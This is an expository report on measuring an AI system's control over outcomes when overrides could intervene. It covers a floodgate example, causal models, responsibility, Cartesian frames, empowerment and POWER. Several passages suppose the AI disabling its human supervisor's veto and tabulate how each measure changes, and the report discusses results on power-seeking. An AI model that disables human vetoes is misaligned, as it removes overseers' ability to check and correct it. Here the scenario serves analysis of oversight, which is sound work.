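# Measuring an AI system's control over outcomes when background conditions could override it

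## The question, and the concepts it needs

An agent has control over an outcome to the extent that the outcome depends on what the agent chooses. What a choice brings about also depends on background conditions, which are circumstances outside the agent's choice. For example, a minister's order takes effect only if no court strikes it down. An override is a background condition that either makes the outcome the same whatever the agent chooses or reverses the outcome after the choice. Anyone measuring an AI system's control has to decide how to treat overrides, including those that hardly ever occur.

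The difficulty arises, for example, when an AI runs a floodgate by choosing "open" or "close". Usually the gate does what the AI chose, but occasionally a human supervisor vetoes any opening or the power fails. The AI's choice doesn't affect which of these conditions holds.

| Condition | Probability | Gate if the AI chooses "open" | Gate if the AI chooses "close" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.97 | open | closed |
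| Supervisor's veto | 0.02 | closed | closed |
| Power cut | 0.01 | closed | closed |

The AI arguably has no control over whether the gate opens, because it can guarantee a closed gate but not an open one. If a farmer upstream needs a guarantee that the water will drain away, the AI cannot give it. Cartesian frames, a mathematical account of agents and their environments, use a strict standard of this kind. The standard does not depend on how likely an override is, so a meteorite with odds of one in a billion would defeat the AI's control as thoroughly as the power cut does.

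Someone who counts cases will prefer the answer "nearly all". If the AI chooses "open" on a thousand nights, the gate should open on about 970 of them, and if it chooses "close", the gate never opens. Choosing "open" instead of "close" therefore raises the probability of an open gate from 0 to 0.97.

The answer "all" also fits how people ordinarily talk. We say a driver controls a car even though a tyre could burst. If we set aside the veto and the power cut as abnormal, the gate always follows the AI's choice. The weak point is treating the veto as abnormal, since the dam's designers put the supervisor there on purpose.

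The choice of answer matters because people will judge AI systems by it, and because it affects whom they blame after a flood. Suppose the AI finds a way to disable the veto. Its control is still "none" on the strict standard, because the power can still fail, and still "all" on the ordinary one, which never included the veto. Only the middle figure changes, from 0.97 to 0.99, which is a small increase given that the gate has lost its only human check.

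### A causal model of the floodgate

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the ones it directly depends on. The gas grill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) is a good pattern: the height of the flame equals the gas level times the igniter, so that without gas, or without a spark, the flame is zero. The floodgate needs four variables that take the value 1 or 0. Command is 1 if the AI chooses "open", Power is 1 if the electricity is on, Veto is 1 if the supervisor blocks opening, and Gate is 1 if the gate opens. Then:

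Gate = Command × Power × (1 − Veto)

The product is 1 only when the AI chooses "open", the power is on and nobody vetoes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language. The values on the right fix the value on the left, not the reverse. If a maintenance crew cranks the gate up by hand, that does not mean the AI chose "open".

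The AI's choice also has causes. Let River be 1 when the water is high, and suppose the AI's program commands the gate to open exactly then, so Command = River. River, Power and Veto are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model. Given these values, the equations determine every other variable.

To intervene on a variable, or set it from outside, is to replace its equation with a fixed value. Someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it with a match, and the flame would then no longer depend on the gas. At the floodgate, an engineer could feed "open" into the control line whatever the river is doing. This replaces Command = River with Command = 1 and leaves the equation for Gate unchanged. The intervention can affect the gate but not the river.

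Setting the command from outside differs from observing nights on which the AI chooses "open". Suppose that, unlike in the table, storms both raise the river and bring down power lines. The AI would then choose "open" mostly on stormy nights, when power cuts are more common, and the gate's success rate on those nights would be below 0.97. Someone reading the logs would wrongly attribute the storms' effect to the command. Setting the command from outside removes its dependence on the weather and isolates the effect of the choice itself, which is what a measure of control should capture.

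Halpern and Hitchcock use the word in another sense when they describe an intervention as a process that "overrides" the usual causal structure. An intervention sets a variable to find out what depends on it, while an override in this report, such as the veto, stops the outcome from depending on the agent's choice.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Evaluating it in the model means keeping the background of the actual occasion, setting the variable to its other value, and solving the equations again. Suppose the AI chose "close" last night and the gate stayed closed. If the AI had chosen "open", the gate would have opened on a normal night, when the product is 1 × 1 × 1, but not in a power cut, when it is 1 × 0 × 1. The log may show the same command and the same closed gate in both cases. If nobody knows what the background was, the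 best answer is a 0.97 probability that the gate would have opened. An investigator learns more when the gate stays closed after the AI chooses "open", because there must then have been an override, and the odds are two to one that it was the veto.

Models also rely on unstated background conditions. The grill's flame needs oxygen, but the model has no variable for it, and the equations hold only because there is enough. The floodgate's equation likewise assumes that ice has not jammed the gate. A modeller could also drop Power and Veto and write Gate = Command. That equation gives the right answers on a normal night, but the verdict "all" now follows from the choice of variables, without any argument for it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that there is not necessarily one right model, and regards it as a virtue that disputes about causes become disputes about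 which model describes the world better. This is more of a problem for measuring control, because whoever chooses the variables also decides which overrides can count.

### What the AI could do, what it did, and what it answers for

"Was the AI in control of the gate?" can be about capacity (what the AI could bring about), actual causation (what it did bring about) or responsibility (what it is accountable for). These three questions can have different answers on the same occasion.

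Capacity comes in several forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with racket and ball, and so has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racket, the same player has only the general ability. An AI at a floodgate without power likewise has only the general ability to open it. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin also separates narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal make-up, from wide ones, which depend on its surroundings too. A copy of the floodgate software on a disconnected laptop has the same narrow abilities as the copy at the river, but it cannot open anything. Vetoes and power cuts take away wide abilities, so a test of the software in isolation cannot measure its control over the gate. Simon Kittle draws a distinction closer still to the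 problem of overrides, between abilities an agent can exercise across a wide range of circumstances and those it can exercise in only a few, with every degree in between. The three verdicts on the floodgate differ on which circumstances belong in that range.

Actual causation concerns whether a particular event brought about a particular outcome, not general tendencies such as smoking causing cancer. The natural test is counterfactual: would the outcome have happened without the event? A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows how the simple form of this test can fail. Two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. The other, who would have fired otherwise, sees her pull the trigger and holds back. Her shot caused the death, yet the dictator would have died even if she had held her fire. Formal definitions of actual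 cause repair the test by applying it in altered circumstances. An AI can also have the capacity to produce an outcome without causing it. If the crew cranks the gate up by hand on a normal night, the AI could have opened the gate but did not cause it to open.

Responsibility needs more than causation. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a running child knocks a visitor into a Ming vase. The visitor is part of the cause of the breakage but is not to blame. The article also splits responsibility into two stages. A driver who hits a parked car is answerable, meaning that the owner may demand an explanation. Whether the driver is also liable to blame depends on that explanation. Swerving to avoid a small boy is an adequate explanation, but swerving to avoid a snail is not. Blame also depends on knowledge. In Halpern's example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets,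 and none of them knows which. That one marksman causes the death, but Halpern's measure averages over what each could know, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Disputes about responsibility are often disputes about which sense of the word is meant. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counts six. An AI may be unable to answer for anything in the way the driver does, in which case the people who built, deployed or supervised it are asked to explain instead. Schemes for auditing AI agents already assess the elements of responsibility separately. *AUDITA* (2026), which covers systems of several autonomous agents, follows the law in making separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm.

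Capacity and responsibility are separate questions, but a worked example in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) shows that capacity can affect responsibility. Two driverless cars approach a snowy junction at right angles. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had braked, 0.2. With neither braking, it was 1.

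Mu and Najib divide the difference using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. The first car's failure to brake adds 0.48 if it joins first (0.6 − 0.12) and 0.8 if it joins second (1 − 0.2), for an average of 0.64. The second car's share, calculated the same way, is 0.24. Both cars failed to brake, but the one with the better chance of stopping bears more of the responsibility. The remaining 0.12 is assigned to neither car, because the risk of a crash would have been 0.12 even if both had braked. Mu and Najib do not offer this as a theory of moral responsibility, and the shares depend on a choice about backgrounds, since each car's contribution is calculated by assuming that the other, when free to choose, does its best to avoid the crash.

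### Kinds of override

In the floodgate's equation, either a power cut or a veto reduces the product to zero. The power cut is a natural event, whereas a person issues the veto, and political philosophy has long treated that difference as important. Isaiah Berlin, whose definition is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, measured negative liberty by what people can do "without interference by other persons". On that definition, a landslide across the road takes away no liberty, but a roadblock does. With an AI, the difference also matters because a power cut is a misfortune, while the veto exists so that the AI does not make the final decision. A single figure of 0.03 for "the gate fails to open" combines the two.

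Overrides also differ in whether they are in use. A standby override is one that someone or something could use but is not using. On a normal night, for example, the supervisor sits at the console and could veto the AI's choice, but lets it stand. Philosophers know standby overrides mainly from an argument by Harry Frankfurt, which Fischer (2012) updates in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*. In Fischer's version, Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that would make him vote for Obama if he showed any inclination to vote for someone else. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and the chip does nothing. Jones could not have voted otherwise, but Fischer still holds him responsible for the vote because the chip plays no part in explaining it.

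An unused override can also be natural. In Fischer's other case, John walks past a drowning child whom he believes he could easily save. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him if he had jumped in. It seems wrong to hold John responsible for failing to save the child, even though the sharks did nothing. Fischer responds that an unused override can change what a person is responsible for, but cannot determine whether the person is responsible for anything.

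*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* raises a different objection, based on cases in which the standby mechanism would help. At the floodgate, this could be a backup generator that starts as soon as the mains fail. The generator is off on a normal night, but it raises the AI's chance of opening the gate from 0.97 to 0.98, and any engineer would count it even when it was not running. Anyone who counts the generator needs a reason not to count a standby override that would block the gate. This seems right as an argument about capacity, though Fischer can still say that responsibility follows other rules.

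However, Jones's chip and the supervisor's unused veto differ in one way. The chip would have acted if Jones had wavered, so his choice made no difference to the vote. The supervisor on a normal night could intervene but would not, so the gate still follows the AI's choice. A measure based only on what would happen under each choice therefore captures the chip's effect on control but not the supervisor's. Philip Pettit's account of liberty as non-domination, one of the views in *Liberty*, does cover the supervisor's kind of power, because it counts a person as free only if nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily, whether or not anyone ever does.

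## Control that must hold in every possible environment

Pettit's account counts a power to interfere even if nobody uses it. Cartesian frames apply an equally demanding test to every background condition, including natural ones. The test is for worst-case control, meaning that an agent controls an outcome only if it could still determine that outcome under every condition that could arise. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the frames in 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers as a way to study the options in a decision before asking which is best.

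### Options, environments and worlds

A Cartesian frame C = (A, E, ·) over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options, a set E of possible environments, and a rule · that gives the world a·e resulting from option a in environment e. A frame with finitely many options and environments can be written as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment, and a world in each cell.

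*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes an environment as "what the world is as a function of my behavior", so a single environment can specify how a supervisor would react to each of the agent's possible choices, as well as conditions like the weather or the power supply. A Cartesian frame records only what the agent could do, with no probabilities, preferences or prediction of what it will do.

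An outcome is a set S of worlds. "The gate is open", for example, is the set of all worlds in which the gate is open. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of lecture slides, gives three definitions:

- S is ensurable if there is an option a such that a·e is in S for every environment e.
- S is preventable if there is an option a such that a·e is outside S for every environment e.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

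In the table, an agent controls S when one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it, so the two rows share no world. Conversely, if two rows share no world, the worlds in one row form an outcome that the agent can ensure by choosing that row and prevent by choosing the other. An agent therefore controls some outcome exactly when two of its rows share no world.

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella when the weather may be rainy or sunny:

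| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

Here ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, ns is the world with no umbrella and sun, and so on. The agent can ensure {ur, us} by taking the umbrella and prevent it by leaving the umbrella at home, so it controls whether it has an umbrella. It can also ensure any larger set that contains a whole row, such as "umbrella or rain", which makes seven ensurable outcomes in all. Of these, only {ur, us} and {nr, ns} are controllable. The agent has no control over the rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

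The definitions require a single option that works in every environment. Suppose the agent wants to have an umbrella exactly when it rains, which is the outcome {ur, ns}. Taking the umbrella achieves this in the rain and leaving it behind achieves it in the sun, but neither option's row lies inside {ur, ns}, so an agent that cannot see the weather cannot ensure it. If the agent can look out of the window first, it gains two more options, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny". It then controls four outcomes, including {ur, ns}.

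### The meteor

Garrabrant next adds an environment in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. There is then no question of an umbrella, and the result is a single world, m:

| Option | Rain | Sun | Meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us | m |
| No umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it rains | ur | ns | m |
| Umbrella only if it is sunny | nr | us | m |

Every row now contains m, the meteor world, so no two rows are disjoint and the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure {ur, us, m}, which means "umbrella, unless there is a meteor", and it can prevent {ur, us} by leaving the umbrella at home. But it can't both ensure and prevent the same outcome, because every outcome it can ensure includes m and no outcome it can prevent does.

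The result holds for any frame with an environment e\* in which every option leads to the same world, w\*. Let S be any outcome.

1. If w\* is in S, every option leads into S when e\* holds. No option keeps the world out of S in every environment, so S is not preventable.
2. If w\* is outside S, every option leads outside S when e\* holds. No option guarantees S, so S is not ensurable.

Either way S is not controllable, and since S could be any outcome, the agent controls nothing. The proof does not depend on how many other environments there are or on how probable e\* is.

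In the floodgate example, suppose the only possible worlds are "open" and "closed". A power cut leaves the gate closed whichever option the AI chooses, so that environment alone is enough to mean that, under the strict definition, the AI has no control.

If each world also records the AI's command, the two rows no longer share a world, and the AI controls its own command. It still doesn't control the gate, because the gate is closed in every world of the power-cut column. The proof works for any outcome S when some environment settles whether S holds, even if the worlds in that environment's column differ in other ways.

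An agent can also lack worst-case control when no environment fixes the outcome by itself. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah summarises the theory with an example in which the atmosphere is an "agent" that either traps sunlight or does not, and the ice sheets in its environment either melt or do not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere's choice changes the outcome in both environments. However, trapping sunlight makes the world hot or neutral, and not trapping it makes the world neutral or cool. Because both choices can lead to a neutral world, the atmosphere controls nothing. It can only ensure "neutral or warmer" and prevent "hot".

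These examples suggest that worst-case control over a gate is a strong finding, because the AI would keep that control even if an opponent picked the environment. A finding of no control is much weaker, because one remote possibility is enough to produce it, so it should give little reassurance to someone assessing a dangerous system.

### Assuming an environment away

Garrabrant and colleagues fix this with an operation called assuming, which removes some columns from the table before we determine what the agent controls. They choose a subset F of the environments and replace (A, E, ·) with (A, F, ·), leaving the options and the remaining results unchanged. Assuming that there is no meteor restores the agent that can see the weather and its four controllable outcomes.

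Removing both the veto and the power cut gives the AI control over the floodgate. Removing only one does not, because the other still keeps the gate shut whatever the AI chooses. If there were a hundred such overrides, an analyst would have to remove all of them before the verdict changed.

Removing environments from the list never makes a controllable outcome uncontrollable, and it may make other outcomes controllable. If an option leads into S in every environment on the list, it still does so in every environment that remains, and the same is true of an option that keeps the world out of S.

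In the extreme case, only one environment remains. Each row then contains just one world, and the agent controls every outcome that one of its options brings about and another does not. The AI controls the gate if the only environment left is a normal night, but not if it is the power cut, because the gate is then closed whichever option the AI takes. If rain is the only weather left, even the umbrella agent that cannot see outside controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

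An analyst can therefore change the result from "controls nothing" to "controls everything its options differ on" by choosing which columns to keep. The formalism allows any of these choices, and it treats "there is no meteor" the same way as "it is raining" or "the supervisor is asleep". A reason to prefer one assumption has to come from outside the frame, for example from probabilities, as in the multi-agent POWER measure, or from a normality ordering.

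Still, stating the assumptions has an advantage over writing Gate = Command and leaving the overrides out of the model. An engineer can check and dispute the claim that "the AI controls the gate, assuming that the power is on and nobody vetoes." The advantage disappears if a summary leaves out the assumptions.

### A supervisor who vetoes only "open"

Unlike a meteor or a power cut, a veto often depends on the AI's choice, because the supervisor has nothing to block if the AI chooses "close". An example without power cuts can represent this, with either a lenient or a strict supervisor who may be on duty. The lenient supervisor would let the gate open, while the strict one would veto any opening. In the world "vetoed", the gate is shut because the supervisor stepped in, and in the world "closed", it is shut without a veto.

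| AI's choice | Lenient supervisor | Strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open | vetoed |
| Close | closed | closed |

The two rows have no world in common, so the AI controls whether the gate stays shut without a veto. It can also prevent a veto by choosing "close", but it cannot ensure one. It has no control over whether the gate opens, because the gate never opens under the strict supervisor.

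An analyst who wants to assume that there is no veto can delete the strict supervisor's column by hand. Garrabrant also defines a version of assuming that starts from worlds. *Cartesian frames definitions*, a reference list for his series of posts, defines assuming an outcome S as keeping only the environments in which every option leads into S. If S is "no veto", this removes the strict supervisor, because choosing "open" would lead to a veto. Both methods leave only the lenient supervisor, so the AI then controls the gate.

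The results agree here, but the version based on worlds is easy to misread. Assuming "no veto happens" removes every environment in which a veto *could* happen, even if none does. For example, it removes the strict supervisor, even though no veto happens when that supervisor is on duty and the AI chooses "close". A log of a thousand nights without a veto would therefore not justify the assumption, because the strict supervisor may have been on duty every night while the AI kept choosing "close".

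The two methods give different results once the AI has a third option, "open fully", which even the lenient supervisor would veto. Each supervisor's column now contains a veto, so assuming "no veto" by worlds deletes both supervisors. With no environments left, any claim about "every environment" is trivially true, so the AI counts as controlling every outcome, even the impossible one that contains no worlds. Deleting only the strict supervisor by hand, or removing "open fully" before making the assumption, gives the sensible answer that the AI controls the gate. Garrabrant calls restricting the agent's options "committing".

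A more cautious rule deletes an environment only if *every* option there leads to a veto. It deletes nothing in the two-option table, because "close" avoids a veto under either supervisor. In the meteor case, the cautious and sweeping rules delete the same environments, because if one option ends in the meteor world, every option does.

*Cartesian frames definitions* calls an agent powerless outside S if, whenever one of its options leads outside S in some environment, all its options lead to the same world in that environment. The umbrella agent is powerless outside the set of worlds without a meteor. If the worlds record only the gate and the power supply, the AI is likewise powerless outside the set of worlds in which the power is on. But it is not powerless outside the set of worlds without a veto, since it can avoid the veto by choosing "close". When an agent is powerless outside S,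 the rules "could lead outside S" and "must lead outside S" remove the same environments. When the agent's own choice triggers the override, as with many forms of human oversight, the analyst has to say which rule is in use.

Analysing nights with a veto and nights without one separately, and then combining the results, fails for a property that the environment does not fully determine. Shah points out that an environment that guarantees neither the property nor its absence is left out of both halves. Assuming a veto removes the lenient supervisor, who never vetoes, and also the strict one, who does not veto "close". Assuming no veto removes the strict one too, so the analysis leaves out the only check on the AI in this example.

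The AI also cannot base its choice on the veto as it could on the weather, because the veto depends on that choice. Under the strict supervisor, no choice satisfies the policy "choose 'close' if there is a veto, and otherwise 'open'". Choosing "open" brings a veto, so the policy requires "close", but choosing "close" brings no veto, so the policy requires "open". If the AI could see which supervisor was on duty, it could base its choice on that, but the gate would still never open under the strict one.

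### One-sided guarantees and forcing

Garrabrant also offers a way to avoid the meteor result without assuming anything, by reporting what an agent can ensure, or what it can ensure and prevent, instead of what it can control. In a comment on *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020), he added that early versions of the theory had only ensurables and that controllables came much later. He emphasized controllables because they have other convenient properties and because one can use assuming when an agent has none.

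For the floodgate, the alternative report would include the AI's ability to guarantee a closed gate. That is more useful than "controls nothing", particularly to a town downstream that needs the gate to stay shut. If the worlds are detailed enough, the report also shows the effect of disabling the veto, which the verdict on control does not. Suppose the worlds are "open", "closed with the power on" and "closed with the power off". While the supervisor can veto, choosing "open" could lead to any of the three, so it guarantees nothing. Once the AI has disabled the veto, choosing "open" guarantees that the gate opens unless the power is off.

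Logicians who study games call this idea powers, or forcing. A player can force a set of results if some strategy makes the game end in that set whatever the other player does. *A new game equivalence, its logic and algebra* (van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist) describes a game in which player A can end play at once with result p or hand the move to player E, who then picks q or r. A can force {p} by ending play and {q, r} by handing over the move. E can force {p, q} by planning to pick q, and {p, r} by planning to pick r.

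Every set of outcomes that A can force shares at least one outcome with every set that E can force. Otherwise, the game would have no possible result when both players used their forcing strategies. So if the supervisor can force the gate to stay shut, the AI cannot force it open. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* notes a similar trade-off for frames, between what an agent can ensure and what its environment, treated as an agent, could prevent.

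In games where the players see every move, if one player cannot force a result, the other can prevent it. This rule fails when players act without seeing each other's moves. For example, the umbrella agent that cannot see outside cannot force its umbrella to match the weather, but if the weather were a player choosing blindly, it could not force a mismatch either. So showing that an AI cannot guarantee an outcome does not show that a human, or anything else, can prevent it.

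A list of guarantees can be the same for an AI that gets a floodgate open on 97 per cent of the nights it tries and for one that never can. By the usual definition, anyone who can force {p} can also force every larger set that contains p. With only "open" and "closed" as worlds, the AI at the floodgate can ensure {closed} and, trivially, {open, closed}. An AI connected to a gate that someone has welded shut can ensure the same two sets.

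Van Benthem and colleagues propose a finer notion, the basic power, which is the exact set of results that remain possible once a player has fixed a strategy. In a table, it is the set of worlds in a row. Basic powers distinguish the welded gate, which has only {closed}, from the working floodgate, which also has {open, closed}. But the row for "open" would still be {open, closed} if the gate responded to the command on only one night in a hundred. Capturing how often the gate responds requires weights on the columns, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities over environments to future work.

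## Control averaged over likely backgrounds

Once the columns have weights, each background counts in proportion to its probability. The meteor doesn't have to be excluded, because a meteor with odds of one in a billion lowers the agent's control by only about a billionth. However, this method requires someone to supply the probabilities.

### Average control

Average control over an outcome is the probability of the outcome if the agent chooses it, minus its probability if the agent chooses against it. In the floodgate example, the AI's average control is 0.97 and its worst-case control is zero. Conditional control is the same difference calculated only over normal nights, which is 1 − 0 = 1.

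Statisticians call this difference the average causal effect. *On Measuring Influence in Avoiding Undesired Future* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a two-way choice as the expected result when someone sets the choice to 1, minus the expected result when someone sets it to 0. The probabilities have to come from setting the command from outside, not from the logs, as the storm example showed.

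The subtraction removes credit for what would have happened anyway. If a gate stood open on 97 per cent of nights whatever the AI chose, the AI's average control over the gate would be 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.

Tao and colleagues argue that the average causal effect is a poor guide to which variables are worth changing. They propose a measure called influence power, which compares the outcome under a variable's best setting with the outcome when the variable is left alone. Suppose that without the AI an old timer would send the command "open" on 80 per cent of nights. The gate would then open with probability 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.776, so the AI could raise that probability by at most 0.97 − 0.776 = 0.194. Its average control would still be 0.97, since the gate would follow its choice as closely as before.

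Influence power also accounts for what people can do later. In one of Tao and colleagues' examples, a skin test for an allergy has no effect on whether a patient recovers, so its average causal effect is zero, but its influence power is 0.162 because it helps a doctor decide whether to inject a drug. In another example, a variable has an average causal effect of 0.64 but no influence power, because a later action secures the best available chance of success whatever the variable's value.

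An average also depends on which backgrounds it includes. Two floodgates might each respond to the AI's commands on 97 per cent of nights, with failures coming at random at the first gate, while at the second the power fails on exactly the 3 per cent of nights when the river floods. Average control over the year is 0.97 at both gates, but on flood nights it is 0.97 at the first and 0 at the second. The farmer upstream needs the flood-night figures, so we still have to choose which backgrounds to average over, even when we weight them by likelihood.

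### Empowerment

Average control needs a particular outcome and a choice for or against it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure that needs neither. It treats the route from an agent's action to the later state of the world as a communication channel, like a telegraph line, and measures the largest amount of information the agent's choice could carry along it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write it as

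Empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Here A is the action and S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. H(S) is the uncertainty about S before the action is known, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the available actions. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

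Suppose the AI at the floodgate randomly chooses "open" on half of all nights, and its sensors show only the gate's position.

1. The gate is open with probability 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485, so the uncertainty about it is 0.999 bit.
2. If the AI chose "close", no uncertainty remains. If it chose "open", the gate is open with probability 0.97 and shut with probability 0.03, which leaves 0.194 bit. The average of 0 and 0.194 is 0.097.
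3. The choice therefore carries 0.999 − 0.097 = 0.902 bit.

Choosing "open" on 48 per cent of nights instead gives the maximum, 0.903 bit, which is the AI's empowerment. It would be exactly 1 bit if only normal nights counted. Overrides with a total probability of 0.03 reduce it by almost a tenth of a bit because a shut gate could then mean either that the AI chose "close" or that it chose "open" and failed.

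These figures assume that the AI doesn't know the background when it chooses. Salge and colleagues distinguish this context-free empowerment from the average for an agent that knows the state of the world. An AI that knew the background would have 1 bit of empowerment on a normal night and none during a veto or a power cut, for an average of 0.97 bits. If a light on the console showed it only whether the power was on, the average would be 0.92 bits. Knowing more about the background never lowers average empowerment, so an agent can gain empowerment by learning about its overrides without removing any.

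The agent may also be wrong about the background conditions. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, calculated from the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the agent's beliefs. If the AI believed that nobody ever vetoed, its subjective empowerment would be 0.96 bit, while its objective empowerment would still be 0.90 bit. An evaluator needs the objective figure to know what the system can do, but the subjective figure may better predict what it will try.

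When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated it with an agent in a maze that could move in four directions or stay still. The agent's five-step empowerment at any square depended only on how many squares it could reach in five moves.

This makes empowerment easy to apply to very different agents, but it also leaves out how much anyone values the states. If an electrician swapped the floodgate's wires, so that "close" opened the gate and "open" shut it, empowerment would still be 0.90 bit, but average control over opening would fall from 0.97 to −0.97. An agent would flood the valley unless it knew about the swap and adapted.

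### POWER: average success over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, reintroduce goals without needing to know which goal the agent has. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and call the formal measure POWER. They use it to prove results about when power-seeking is optimal, but the definition can also serve as a measure of control.

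The agent moves between states by taking actions, and a goal is a reward function R, which gives each state a number. V\*(s) is the most total reward an agent with that goal can expect if it starts in state s and acts optimally. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. POWER at s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over goals of (V\*(s) − R(s)).

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front turns a total over many steps into an average per step.

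To apply this to the floodgate, suppose the gate stays where the first command leaves it. Give "open" and "closed" independent random values, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An AI with full control always gets the higher value, which averages 2/3. If the gate is welded shut, the AI gets the value of "closed", which averages 1/2. At the real floodgate, the AI prefers "closed" half the time and always gets it. The other half of the time it prefers "open", and gets the higher value with probability 0.97 and the lower one, which averages 1/3, with probability 0.03. The result is

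½ × 2/3 + ½ × (0.97 × 2/3 + 0.03 × 1/3) = 0.662.

For a single choice between two results, if average control is positive, POWER with these random values equals 1/2 plus one sixth of average control, so the two measures differ only in scale.

| Measure | Gate welded shut | Floodgate as it is | Veto disabled | Normal nights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case control | none | none | none | full |
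| Average control | 0 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 |
| POWER | 0.500 | 0.662 | 0.665 | 0.667 |

POWER depends on the set of goals and their weights. If every goal in the set favours a closed gate, the AI has as much POWER over a welded gate as over a working one. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a state that an agent can never leave. If the only goal is to be in that state, being stuck there gives maximal POWER. To address this, they compare two states under every reshuffling of the rewards among the states. They define one state as having at least as much POWER as another for most distributions if, for every starting distribution, it has at least as much under at least half of the reshufflings.

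Turner and colleagues also give two reasons for preferring POWER to empowerment. Empowerment requires choosing a horizon, the number of steps to look ahead, and in one of their examples its value depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. In another example, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, even though only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later state independently. POWER is higher at that state when rewards are independent and identically distributed. They accept that a modified empowerment, based on whole trajectories, might handle these cases.

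### POWER when other agents are acting

So far, the floodgate example has treated the supervisor's vetoes as another random background condition, but a supervisor has goals, and a second AI might too. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021), from a project that Turner supervised, extends the measure to games in which each player draws a goal from a known distribution and all players then act at the same time. A player's POWER is the best reward it can expect for each of its possible goals, given the other players' strategies, averaged over those goals.

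In the discussion under the post, Turner recalled first thinking of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. This would have been similar to worst-case control, with opponents in place of meteors. He came to think it was not quite right, and he and Stavrianos held the other players' strategies fixed instead. Turner compared this to the original measure, where the agent's situation is the state it is in, whereas in a game played once it is what everyone else is doing.

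The AI's multi-agent POWER is 0.665 if the supervisor's strategy is never to veto, 0.662 if it is to veto 2 per cent of openings at random, and 0.5 if it is to veto every opening. Under Turner's first idea, the result is 0.5 in all three cases, because the supervisor has the same button each time. An unused veto therefore does not reduce multi-agent POWER, even though it may still affect how the AI behaves.

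The main theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to a fixed total. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Each player's POWER is at least its expected reward, because the player could always keep its present strategy, and the two are equal only if that strategy is already a best response. Since the expected rewards add up to the fixed total, the players' POWER must add up to at least as much.

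For example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and the second wins 1 if they differ, so the total is always 1. Suppose both always show heads. The first player wins and can't do better, so its POWER is 1. The second loses, but could win every time by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. If both toss their coins fairly, neither can expect more than 1/2 from any choice, so the sum drops to 1. The extra POWER in the first case comes from the second player's mistake, which raises both players' POWER because the second could correct it and the first benefits from it.

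Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players become more capable, since each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. This has been proved only for constant-sum games. He suspects that all players can have maximal POWER at once if they want the same thing. A person can also lose power without competing against anyone. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an assistant that maximises its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's, if it often enough picks actions that help the user at the bystander's expense.

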